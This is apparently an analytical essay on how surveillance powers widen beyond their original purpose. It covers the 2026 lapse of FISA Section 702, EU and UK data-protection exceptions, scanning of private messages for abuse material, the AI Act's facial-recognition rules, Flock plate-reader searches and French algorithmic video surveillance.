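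Several of the FBI's new legal limits were already bureau practice, such as leaving Section 702 data out of a search by default. Putting them in law still matters because an FBI director can drop an internal policy but not a statute. The law also newly requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each query about an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit all such queries within 180 days. It bars political appointees from taking part in approving the most sensitive queries.

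The ban on crime-only queries has exceptions for threats to life and for evidence that the government must preserve or disclose in a court case. The FBI did not use the threat-to-life exception in 2025, but its queries under the court-evidence exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. The FBI may run these queries to find material that helps the defendant, and their number depends on which cases come to trial, so the increase does not necessarily show that the exception is becoming a loophole.

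According to another official figure, from 2023 to 2025 the FBI did not open any criminal investigations of Americans outside national security based on Section 702 data. This is evidence against the fear that the data is used for ordinary policing, but the figure excludes any use of the data in investigations that were already open.

### The value of the programme and the case for a warrant

The government presents Section 702 as nearly irreplaceable. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president, relies on the programme. By ODNI's count, the programme contributed to 95 per cent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats and 53 per cent of its reporting on China. The administration also credits it with stopping a terrorist attack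 on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024.

These claims concern the collection as a whole. A warrant rule for queries about Americans would not change the surveillance of foreigners, so the figures are weak evidence on whether the FBI needs to search for the Ohio dealer without a judge's approval. The intelligence agencies argue that warrants would badly slow urgent investigations. FBI and Justice Department staff also told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General they were worried that the fall in queries, which some blamed on "audit fatigue", meant the FBI might be missing important threats.

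Just Security uses these arguments to support requiring warrants. When the FBI made 200,000 queries a year, the government said that warrants would overwhelm the courts. That objection is much weaker if there are only a few thousand queries. Most proposals would also let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, and apply for a warrant only if so. By the government's statistics, that would eliminate 62 to 98 per cent of applications. A judge's decision could also replace several layers of internal approval, and agents would no longer risk discipline for misjudging the test.

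The workload argument is persuasive, although it relies on figures that the same article calls incomplete. It also leaves a harder problem unsolved. Agents often run a query early in an investigation, before they have the evidence needed for a warrant. They may not yet know whether the dealer is a spy, a spy's victim or just someone who sells machine parts. The amendments Congress considered included exceptions meant to address this, for emergencies, for people who consent to the search and for known signs of a cyberattack. Those would cover many victims, but not an early suspicion that turns out to be right. A warrant rule would probably lead to the loss of some intelligence, and the public figures do not show how much, because they do not include what queries about Americans have prevented.

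### The lapse of 2026

The two-year limit meant that Congress had to vote again by 20 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026) reported that President Trump wanted an 18-month extension, but House Republicans could not agree. Just before the deadline, both chambers voted to extend the law by ten days. They then added another 45 days, according to Del Valle's *Congress keeps kicking surveillance reform down the road* (2026).

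Support fell further when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI temporarily. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that many Democrats who had backed the law withdrew their support. The House voted against a further extension, the privacy group EPIC (2026) reported, and the sunset clause took effect on 12 June. It repealed all of FISA's Title VII, including both the surveillance power and two sections Congress had passed alongside it that required a court order, based on probable cause, to target Americans abroad.

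Surveillance continued after that night. The 2008 law lets orders and directives already in force run until their own expiry dates, and the FISA court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, a few weeks before the original deadline, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Michigan Public (2026) reported that companies that refuse to help risk fines of $250,000 a day, and Goitein expected the court to deal quickly with any that refused. The court set a precedent in 2008, when it ruled that directives under an earlier surveillance law remained binding after that law had expired.

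The sunset clause forced Congress to reopen the subject, so supporters of the programme could not wait for critics to lose interest. But the old approvals removed much of the urgency, because lawmakers could let the law expire in June knowing that the surveillance would continue for nine months.

After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, supporters of the programme in both parties began pressing to renew it before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702". Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said the plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The heads of ODNI, the CIA and the Justice Department warned in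 a joint letter that delay would endanger lives.

Ron Wyden, the senator behind one of the reform bills, opposes any renewal in the outgoing Congress without major changes. On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to adding an extension to the defence bill without proper debate and a vote. They asked for a warrant rule and for the government to stop buying personal information from data brokers, which agencies can do without a court order.

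The law was still lapsed in early December 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, covers the defence bill only up to 18 November, when negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702.

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual order, with probable cause, for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. The system for such orders handled about 600 targets in 2025 and probably could not handle 350,000. In June, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to find other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap, the Congressional Research Service reports. Such an order would not automatically include the court review, audits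 or yearly figures that Congress required for Section 702.

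## How European data law widens its security exceptions

Unlike FISA, which regulates particular kinds of surveillance, European law starts from a general rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, imposes purpose limitation on almost every organisation that handles personal data. The security exceptions to this rule are scattered across EU and national law. Governments have gained longer lists of permitted aims and new powers to keep data, while courts have struck down some of the broadest measures.

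### Four ways around purpose limitation

Suppose a company runs car parks and records number plates to bill drivers. Under the GDPR, those records can come to be used for security in four ways.

Article 2 excludes some activities from the GDPR. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so if an intelligence service obtains the plate records, the GDPR does not govern what the service does with them. Police work is also outside the GDPR, but a separate directive covers it and lets police reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. The company remains subject to the GDPR, so it needs a justification for handing the records over.

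Governments have tried to extend the national-security exclusion to cover companies. In *Privacy International*, a 2020 case about British agencies' bulk collection of communications data, the UK argued that EU law did not apply to measures taken for national security. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that EU privacy law applies to a law that makes companies keep or hand over data, because such a law regulates those companies. The exclusion covers only what the state does by its own means.

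Article 6(4) deals with reuse. The company may want to search its records for cars that turn up wherever thieves have stolen catalytic converters. To decide whether this is compatible with billing, it must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for drivers, and safeguards such as encryption. The answer isn't obvious, because drivers might expect a car park to guard against theft but probably not to compile a list of suspicious visitors.

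The company can skip this assessment if the driver consents, or if a law provides for the reuse and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the aims listed in Article 23. These aims go well beyond security. Swedish building firms, for example, must keep staff registers so that the tax agency can check for undeclared work. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), one firm wanted to use another's register as evidence in a dispute over a construction bill. The Court of Justice accepted that a national court could order its disclosure if the court weighed the workers' interests and considered whether less data would do.

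Article 23 itself lets EU or national law restrict people's rights, such as the right to see their data or to object to its use. It lists ten aims, including national security, public security, fighting crime, taxation and the enforcement of civil claims. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced listed seven. Any restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The GDPR also added a safeguard that the 1995 directive lacked. The law that imposes the restriction must contain specific provisions, where relevant, on eight matters:

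- the purposes of the processing
- the categories of data
- the extent of the restriction
- safeguards against abuse
- who may rely on it
- how long they may store the data
- the risks to people's rights
- whether people will be told about the restriction

The UK's immigration exemption, passed in 2018 while the country was still applying the GDPR, failed this test. It let an organisation refuse a person's request to see their data if answering would be likely to prejudice "effective immigration control". In 2019 the High Court accepted that immigration control was an important public interest. The exemption stated which rights it removed, but it had no specific safeguards against abuse and no rules on storage, and any organisation could invoke it, not just the immigration authorities. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful because it lacked the provisions that Article 23 requires.

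The government then limited the exemption to the Home Office and put the safeguards in a policy document. Judges rejected that version too, in 2023, because ministers could change the document without going back to Parliament. A third version, in 2024, kept the exemption but wrote the safeguards into law, after the government had lost twice in court to a campaign group that could afford to sue.

The fourth way, legitimate interests, needs no new legislation. A company may process data if this is necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people affected outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. It adds that a company has a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime to the authorities in individual cases, so the car park could report a thief it caught on camera.

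Searching every driver's records on behalf of the police is harder to justify. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a company like Meta cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with police to prevent or detect crime, because this is unrelated to its business. A legal duty could justify the processing. The ruling places an important limit on voluntary safety monitoring, though it leaves room for a company to protect its own service.

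### Keeping everyone's communications data

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, the EU's privacy law for communications, requires phone and internet companies to delete or anonymise traffic data, such as who called whom and when, once they no longer need it to carry or bill a communication. It lets governments make exceptions for security and fighting crime. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU turned that option into a duty with the Data Retention Directive, which made companies keep everyone's data in case investigators needed it later.

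The Court of Justice has been redrawing the limits ever since.

| Measure or ruling | Data | Purpose | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Retention Directive, 2006 | All users' traffic, location and subscriber data, but no content, for 6 to 24 months | Serious crime, as each country defined it | Data security rules; each country decided who could have access |
| *Digital Rights Ireland*, 2014 | The same | The same | Court annulled the directive because its safeguards were inadequate |
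| *Tele2 Sverige*, 2016 | Traffic and location data of targeted groups or areas only | Serious crime | A court or independent body approves access, except in urgent cases; data stays in the EU |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2020 | All users' traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is real and present or foreseeable | Time-limited order, open to review by a court or independent body |
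| The same ruling | All users' IP addresses | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Retention for a limited period |
| *La Quadrature du Net*, 2024 | All users' IP addresses and the names behind them | Any crime, including copyright infringement | Strict separation from other data; independent review before the most revealing uses |

In its 2014 ruling, the court objected that the directive covered people with no connection to crime and set no objective limits on who could see their data. But national laws based on the directive stayed in force. The day after the ruling, the telecoms company Tele2 told Sweden's regulator that it would stop keeping the data, and the regulator ordered it to resume. In the resulting case, the court gave its strictest ruling of the series, holding that EU law did not allow any country to make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data,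 even to fight serious crime.

In 2020 the Court made an exception for national security. In a chapter of Straub's *Privatsphäre* (2023), Maria Tzanou calls this an important departure from earlier case law, which had drawn clear red lines. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, moved in the same direction in 2021, calling bulk interception "a valuable technological capacity" and focusing on the safeguards around it. Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, one of that court's judges, said the ruling fundamentally altered the balance between privacy and public security in Europe. Tzanou thinks the shift may be a less naive approach to surveillance if courts keep it within bounds, but notes that it offers governments relatively easy fixes.

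A time limit is a weak safeguard if the threat never ends. In October 2021, France used the new exception to order companies to keep traffic and location data for a year, and it then issued further one-year orders. Each order may have been justified, since France has faced a persistent terrorist threat, but for phone users the effect is close to permanent retention.

But the Court has refused to let police use data kept for national security in ordinary criminal investigations. In a 2022 case brought by Graham Dwyer, an Irishman convicted of murder partly on the basis of phone records, several governments argued that serious crime should count as a threat to national security, or at least that police should be able to use data already stored to meet such a threat. The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if police could search this data, the ban on keeping everyone's data to fight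 crime would have no effect. Dwyer's conviction still stood, because the Irish courts admitted the evidence anyway. Later in 2022, the Court also ruled against a German law, even though it required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and most other traffic data for ten.

The 2024 ruling concerned a French agency that polices online copyright. Agents for film and music companies collect the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) of people who share files illegally. The agency asks internet providers for the names behind the addresses and sends those people warnings. If someone is caught a third time, the agency can refer them to prosecutors, sometimes only for failing to secure their own connection, which carries a fine of up to €1,500.

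In 2020 the Court had said that keeping everyone's IP addresses was a serious intrusion, which only serious crime could justify. Now it held that the intrusion need not be serious if providers store the addresses in a "watertight" way, separately from names and other traffic data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. The addresses could then be used to investigate any crime. The Court's main reason was that when an offence is committed entirely online, the IP address may be the only clue to who did it. The Court also required a court or independent body to review a case before the agency linked a person to a third infringement, and said that this review could not be fully automated.

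The ruling widened the purpose from serious crime to any crime by relying on a technical safeguard. Whether that is a good exchange depends on thousands of providers keeping the data separate in their databases, which users cannot check.

The Court of Justice of the EU may now extend the same reasoning to more revealing data. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General whose advice does not bind the Court, proposed extending it to all traffic and location data, according to the Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Countries could then require companies to keep everyone's data for any of the purposes in the ePrivacy directive, as long as watertight separation prevented its combined use throughout the retention period. He also advised the Court to find several rules in the Belgian law before it unlawful. The law required no such separation and let companies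 decide which data to keep and when to extend the storage period.

Whether European law has widened its security exceptions depends on the starting point, as it did with FISA's purpose test. Today's rules are much stricter than the 2006 directive, but their scope is wider than under the 2016 ruling. Protection also depends more than it did under that ruling on controls over how companies store data and how officials use it, as it did with the NSA's phone records.

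### The temporary exception for scanning private messages

Several companies were scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material before EU law gave them special permission. Until December 2020, only the GDPR governed the practice. A new definition then brought webmail and messaging apps under the ePrivacy directive, which bans the interception of communications without users' consent. Regulation 2021/1232 lifted that ban for companies that scan voluntarily. The exception therefore began as a way to keep existing monitoring legal. But the law that later replaced it, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), states that existing practice cannot by itself justify the intrusion.

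Companies scan for known images with software that computes a digital fingerprint of each image, called a hash, and compares it with a database of verified abuse material. New images are harder to find because they have no match in the database, so companies use classifiers. They also use classifiers on text to detect grooming, where an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. All of these methods examine the messages of people whom nobody suspects, but classifiers are more likely to flag an innocent family photo or conversation because they estimate whether material is abusive instead of matching it to verified examples.

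Regulation 2021/1232 was meant to last three years, until August 2024, while the EU agreed on a permanent law. The European Commission proposed one in May 2022, but it was not agreed in time, and the EU extended the exception to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years.

This time the European Parliament offered to extend the exception only on narrower terms, which it set out in March 2026 in *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. The exception would run to August 2027, and companies could look for grooming and new images only after a specific report from a user, a trusted organisation or an authority. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the exception extended unchanged, and talks collapsed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation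 fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, as the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reported. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, but the exception expired on schedule.

Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the day after the expiry that they would continue scanning. They blamed the EU for an "irresponsible failure" to give them legal certainty. Unlike the US agencies after Section 702 lapsed, the companies had no earlier court approvals to rely on.

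Governments then revived the exception. The Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) explains that an expired law cannot be extended, so the whole text had to be passed again as a new regulation. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection. But rejection at this second stage required 360 votes, an absolute majority of all members, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exception therefore returned on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028.

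A measure meant to last three years will thus have applied for more than six, with a gap of about four months. But Parliament succeeded in narrowing its scope to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The 2021 regulation did not exclude them. The change mainly stops companies from relying on the exception to scan messages on a user's device before encryption.

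The 2026 law also has detailed safeguards. Companies must assess the risks of each technology and consult a data protection authority, although companies that were already using a technology without taking these steps received an eight-month grace period. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies may keep flagged data for at most 12 months and only for listed purposes, such as reporting the case, blocking the account or answering police requests about child abuse offences. The restriction to listed purposes applies the principle of purpose limitation within an exception to the normal privacy rules, and it would stop police from using the data in a tax case, for example.

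The regulation lifts the ePrivacy ban but does not provide the legal basis that the GDPR separately requires, so companies must find one themselves. In February 2026, the EU's data protection supervisor repeated its concerns about this and asked for clearer protection against indiscriminate scanning, according to CADE Project's *EDPS issues opinion on proposal to extend interim EU rules*. The 2023 Meta ruling makes it harder to find a legal basis, at least if a company justifies its scanning as help for the police.

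Negotiators are now debating whether the permanent law should keep the temporary exception. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable that the anoni.net community summarises in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament wants searches to target specific users, cover only known material and require a judge's approval. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that the Irish government, which chairs the Council, has considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups directly, though the government denied having contacted them.

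Encryption is also in dispute again. By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes an Irish presidency proposal, leaked on 1 December, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to scanning on people's devices. The next talks are due on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law still applies until 2028.

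Supporters of scanning have a serious case, which is strongest for known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, says that matching these images is effective and preserves privacy, and scanning has helped police find victims. But the governments' plans also cover new images and grooming. A German digital-rights group points out that the Commission's own assessment gave no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate. After five years of a temporary regime, there should have been better evidence on that question.

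### Britain removes the balancing test

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a legal basis to it called "recognised legitimate interests", available since February 2026. It covers national security, public security and defence, emergencies, crime, the safeguarding of vulnerable people, and requests from bodies that need data for a public task. Public authorities cannot use it for their own tasks, so it mainly benefits companies and charities.

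Suppose the car park company wants to check every plate against a list of suspected shoplifters drawn up by local shops. Under the ordinary legitimate-interests test, it must ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the checks are necessary, and whether their benefits outweigh the effects on drivers. Thousands of innocent people would have their movements checked, and someone might be on the list by mistake. Under the new basis, the company has to show only that the checks are necessary to prevent or detect crime, because Parliament has already decided that this aim is important enough.

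The balancing test required the company to consider the people it monitored, including whether they were children or would be surprised by the monitoring. It also produced a written assessment that a regulator could ask to see. Without the test, monitoring must still be "necessary", which rules out checks that are excessive or have an obvious, less intrusive alternative. Drivers can also object, and the company may not use this basis for significant decisions made entirely by machine. But drivers can object only once they know about the checks, whereas the balancing test applied before the checks started.

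The government argued that organisations hesitated to share information in urgent cases because they feared getting the balance wrong. That is a good argument when a charity suspects a child is in danger, but the act also covers routine checks on every customer, where the argument is much weaker because the company has plenty of time to think.

The act also changed purpose limitation directly by listing purposes for which reuse counts as compatible with the original purpose, including public security, crime, safeguarding and tax. An organisation that reuses data for these purposes no longer has to assess the compatibility factors, although stricter rules apply if it collected the data with consent. Ministers can extend both lists by regulation, with Parliament's approval but without a new act. In the terms used for Sweden, the reform weakens safeguards now and makes it easier to widen the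 scope later.

The European Commission nevertheless decided in December 2025 that British law still gave personal data essentially equivalent protection, so data can continue to flow from the EU to Britain. The EU is also revising its own rules. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position in October 2026 on a package to simplify data protection and privacy law.

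### National security and live facial recognition in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them. The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, excluded only military systems, and member governments added national security during the negotiations. Because of the word "exclusively", the act would still apply if an intelligence service lent its face-recognition system to the police to investigate ordinary crimes, though outsiders might have trouble finding out about it.

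The act also bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. There are three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real and present or foreseeable terrorist attack
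- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and may allow fewer of them or none. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. Before using it, they must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

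These exceptions became narrower in some respects before the act passed. The Commission's draft had covered suspects in 32 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban, and the governments wanted broader powers, so the final text was a compromise. Its weak point is the infrastructure, because the cameras must scan everyone who walks past to find one kidnapper, and a city that has installed them for that purpose could use them for others if the law changed.

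The ban and its exceptions have applied since February 2025, but in June 2026 Parliament voted by 423 to 57 for a reform that delays other large parts of the act, as Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reported. The delay mainly affects the rules for high-risk systems, which include facial recognition on recorded footage. Police can use such footage to trace where a person went last week, which may reveal as much as watching them live. The act's specific safeguards for this use will now take effect later than planned.

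## Why a surveillance system, once built, is given new tasks

A city that has already paid for a camera network can add a second use for far less than the first one cost. Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope, in which one decision makes a later one more likely by making it cheaper. This can happen even if nobody treats the first decision as a precedent or changes their mind about what is right.

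### The price of a second use

The first use of a surveillance system has to be worth the cost of building the system plus the cost of running it for that use. Once the system has been paid for, a later use only has to be worth its own running cost.

Suppose a town is considering plate-reading cameras that would cost $1 million to install. All the figures here are invented.

| Use | Benefit | Running cost (m) | Worth building the cameras for? | Worth adding later? |
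|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding stolen cars | $1,300,000 | $200,000 | Yes | Already in use |
| Checking that pupils live in the school district | $60,000 | $10,000 | No | Yes |
| Tracing cars with noisy exhausts | $20,000 | $30,000 | No | No |

Nobody would spend $1,010,000 on a camera system just to get school checks worth $60,000. Once the cameras are up to find stolen cars, the same checks cost only $10,000 and seem well worth adding. Detecting noisy exhausts would still cost more than it is worth, so this mechanism doesn't imply that a system will take on every task anyone can think of.

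The benefits in the table are the town officials' own estimates. If the officials also had to count $70,000 of harm to the families whose movements they look up, the school checks would fail again. Reusing a system is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when the people who decide on the reuse bear none of the harm. Purpose limitation requires someone to justify the second use separately.

Volokh's example is a vote on street cameras. Twenty per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. Thirty per cent of the second and third groups think any cameras cost too much. The full system would get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, but basic cameras get 56 per cent and pass. A few years later, somebody proposes adding face recognition and archives at no extra cost, and 60 per cent vote yes because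 price is no longer an objection. The voters who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

Besides lowering the financial cost of the next project, a first use gives officials experience, which makes that project less risky, and sometimes new legal powers. Volokh cites the legal scholar Peter Swire on Social security numbers, which the US government introduced with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers. Once the numbering system existed, it was tempting to use it for many other purposes.

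Volokh avoided detailed case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. The three cases below have the same limitation. In each, a system was given new tasks, but those tasks might have been introduced even if the system had not already existed.

### A British filter for child abuse images

In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, a filter to block web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of child sexual abuse material. The filter first picks out traffic going to any internet address that hosts a listed page, then checks whether the customer has asked for that exact page. It does not build up records on people, but it has to inspect what they request in order to block pages.

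Seven years later, six film companies asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) describes it as a test case. Mr Justice Arnold granted the order in July 2011, noting that it only required BT to use technology it already used for a different purpose. ISPreview's *Court Ruling Forces UK ISP BT to Block Piracy Websites* (2011) reports that he called the order "narrow and targeted" and the cost to BT "modest and proportionate".

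BT put that cost at about £5,000 initially and £100 for each later notification, as ISPreview's *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy* (2011) reported in October, when the judge settled the details. These sums are m, and they are small because they exclude F. The studios did not have to pay even m. In *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, Arnold reasoned that BT profited from the service the pirates were using, so it could treat blocking as a cost of doing business.

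In 2014 the same judge extended blocking to trade marks. The owners of Cartier and other luxury brands asked the five main internet providers to block sites selling counterfeits. Parliament had created a specific power to order blocking for copyright but not for trade marks, so Arnold relied on the courts' general power to grant injunctions. The providers already had blocking systems, so the remaining cost was adding each site and keeping the block up to date. He concluded that the likely benefit to the brands justified that cost.

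In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the brands, rather than the providers, had to cover the cost of complying with the orders. Companies could still request blocks, but they now had to pay for them, which modestly discourages trivial requests.

In a decade, the targets had gone from images of child abuse to pirated films and fake watches. It is less clear how much of this the original filter caused. Parliament created the copyright power in 2003, before Cleanfeed existed, and Meale (2011), in *NewzBin2*, presents the order as the studios' first success with that power after many years of fighting piracy. The studios would probably have gone to court without the filter, but it made it very hard for BT to argue that blocking was impractical or too expensive.

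Precedent also played a part. Rights holders said on the day of the judgment that it set "a clear legal precedent". Volokh treats precedent as a separate mechanism from cost, but here both favoured extending the system. The two extensions happened in open court with published reasons, so they widened the system without the quiet transformation that Koops calls function creep.

### Licence-plate cameras in the United States

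Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, and AI software that reads number plates and recognises other vehicle features. Police can search the records to see where a car has been. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that the system was in more than 5,000 communities and that the company marketed it mainly to small towns for problems such as carjackings and missing people.

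Each town pays for its own cameras but can let police elsewhere search them. An officer searches the network by typing in a license plate and a reason, and each additional search takes a few seconds. The cost of the cameras is spread over thousands of towns, and the officer's department may have paid for only a handful of the cameras it searches.

Outsiders have been able to see what police use the network for by reading the typed reasons. EFF obtained logs of over 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025, according to Briefly's *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses*. A sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, entered the reason "had an abortion, search for female" for one search, which reached 83,345 cameras. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her health. Records that came out later showed his deputies had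 also opened a death investigation concerning the fetus.

More than 50 agencies ran searches connected with protests. EFF cites police in Lubbock, Texas, who searched 5,966 networks twice for a Tennessee car and gave the reason as "protest veh." Police in Grand Rapids, Michigan, ran five searches of roughly 650 networks at the time of a rally and gave only "Protest" as the reason. A few of the searches were easier to justify because officers were investigating threats against people who attended.

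Police camera networks have been used for immigration enforcement in several ways. 404 Media found that local police looked up cars for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) report based on public records requests, found that at least eight police agencies in the state gave the US Border Patrol direct access to their networks at some point in 2025. Ban the Cams' *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026) reported that Florida's wildlife police ran 38 immigration searches in January 2026, after Flock had introduced new safeguards. Florida has expanded its part in 287(g), a federal programme that deputises state and local police for immigration enforcement.

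The cameras can also take on a new task without anyone running a search, because they compare each passing car with "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for, such as stolen cars. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one list in use across the country targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. When a plate is added to such a list, every camera that checks the list starts looking for that car too.

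Some other uses were close to the invented school checks. *Police License Plate Networks Used for School Enrollment Checks* (2026), an AI-written news report from Machine Herald, summarises an analysis that EFF published in May 2026. The analysis covers searches made to investigate suspected school-enrolment fraud, check the backgrounds of job applicants and follow up noise complaints. *Articles & Evidence*, a list kept by the campaign group Stop Flock, includes a motorcyclist in Georgia who was ticketed for holding a phone, based on Flock footage. Flock had said that its plate readers were not used to enforce traffic laws.

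According to Techdirt, EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people in hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025, often without mentioning a suspected crime. These searches are worse than a change of purpose, because a person's ethnicity is not a reason to look for their car.

These searches are a small part of what police do with the network. The agencies that searched in connection with protests make up a little over one per cent of those in EFF's logs, and the cameras are popular with police because they help to solve crimes. But many log entries don't show what a search was for. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from the activist site Have I Been Flocked?, counts hundreds of thousands of entries whose only stated reason is "inv", "sus" or "test". It also estimates that a small town would have about 150,000 outside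 searches to check every week. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and the true number is unknown.

Flock says that its customers control their data, and it has changed the system in response to criticism. Officers now choose a reason for each search from a fixed menu. In August 2026 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that cities could block outside searches tied to immigration (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). This should help when officers state their purpose honestly, but an officer can choose a different reason from the menu.

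The company has also made outside checks harder. Since December 2025, the network search logs that agencies see have left out officers' names and the plates they looked up, so a town can no longer tell from these logs whether the same officer keeps looking up the same car. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes an officer's explanation that Flock did this to protect police and active investigations. That is reasonable for active cases, but delaying the release of these details would have addressed that concern without removing them permanently.

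Washington State passed a law that limits storage of license plate reader data to 21 days and bans the use of the readers for immigration enforcement, according to the campaign site Fuck Flock. Santa Cruz, California, voted to end its camera contract because out-of-state and federal agencies had been able to access its data. Michigan Public reported in February 2026 that other cities were also dropping the cameras as the Trump administration stepped up immigration enforcement.

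Flock's network fits the cost mechanism better than British web blocking does, because probably nobody would build 83,000 cameras to check school enrolments. Immigration is a more mixed case. Federal policy would have created the demand without Flock, but the network made it cheaper to meet. As with secret searches under the Patriot Act, people expected limits largely because of how the system had been described. The phrase "for carjackings and missing people" was marketing and did not bind the police.

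France has expanded the use of its own plate readers by statute. Police had used them against terrorism and organised crime and to keep order at large events. A 2026 bill added offences such as aggravated theft, fraud and helping foreigners to enter or stay illegally, and raised the storage period from 15 days to a year. Under the bill, police could also consult the records of cars that matched no watchlist, which they could not do before. After a month, they would need a magistrate's approval and could consult these records only for listed offences. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on bills, found this proportionate because investigations of organised crime often take months. It also asked for an explicit ban on face recognition in these searches.

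### France's Olympic video surveillance

The bill that covered the plate readers also extended a trial of AI video surveillance that Parliament had approved for the 2024 Paris Olympics.

The trial itself gave existing cameras a new task. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras but only a few dozen people to watch them. The Olympic law of May 2023 allowed software to watch the footage live and alert staff to eight kinds of event, including abandoned bags, weapons, fires and sudden crowd movements. The law barred face recognition and let the software run only until 31 March 2025, and only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people.

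The law also required an independent evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) covers the software's use by the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

| Task | The committee's view of performance |
|---|---|
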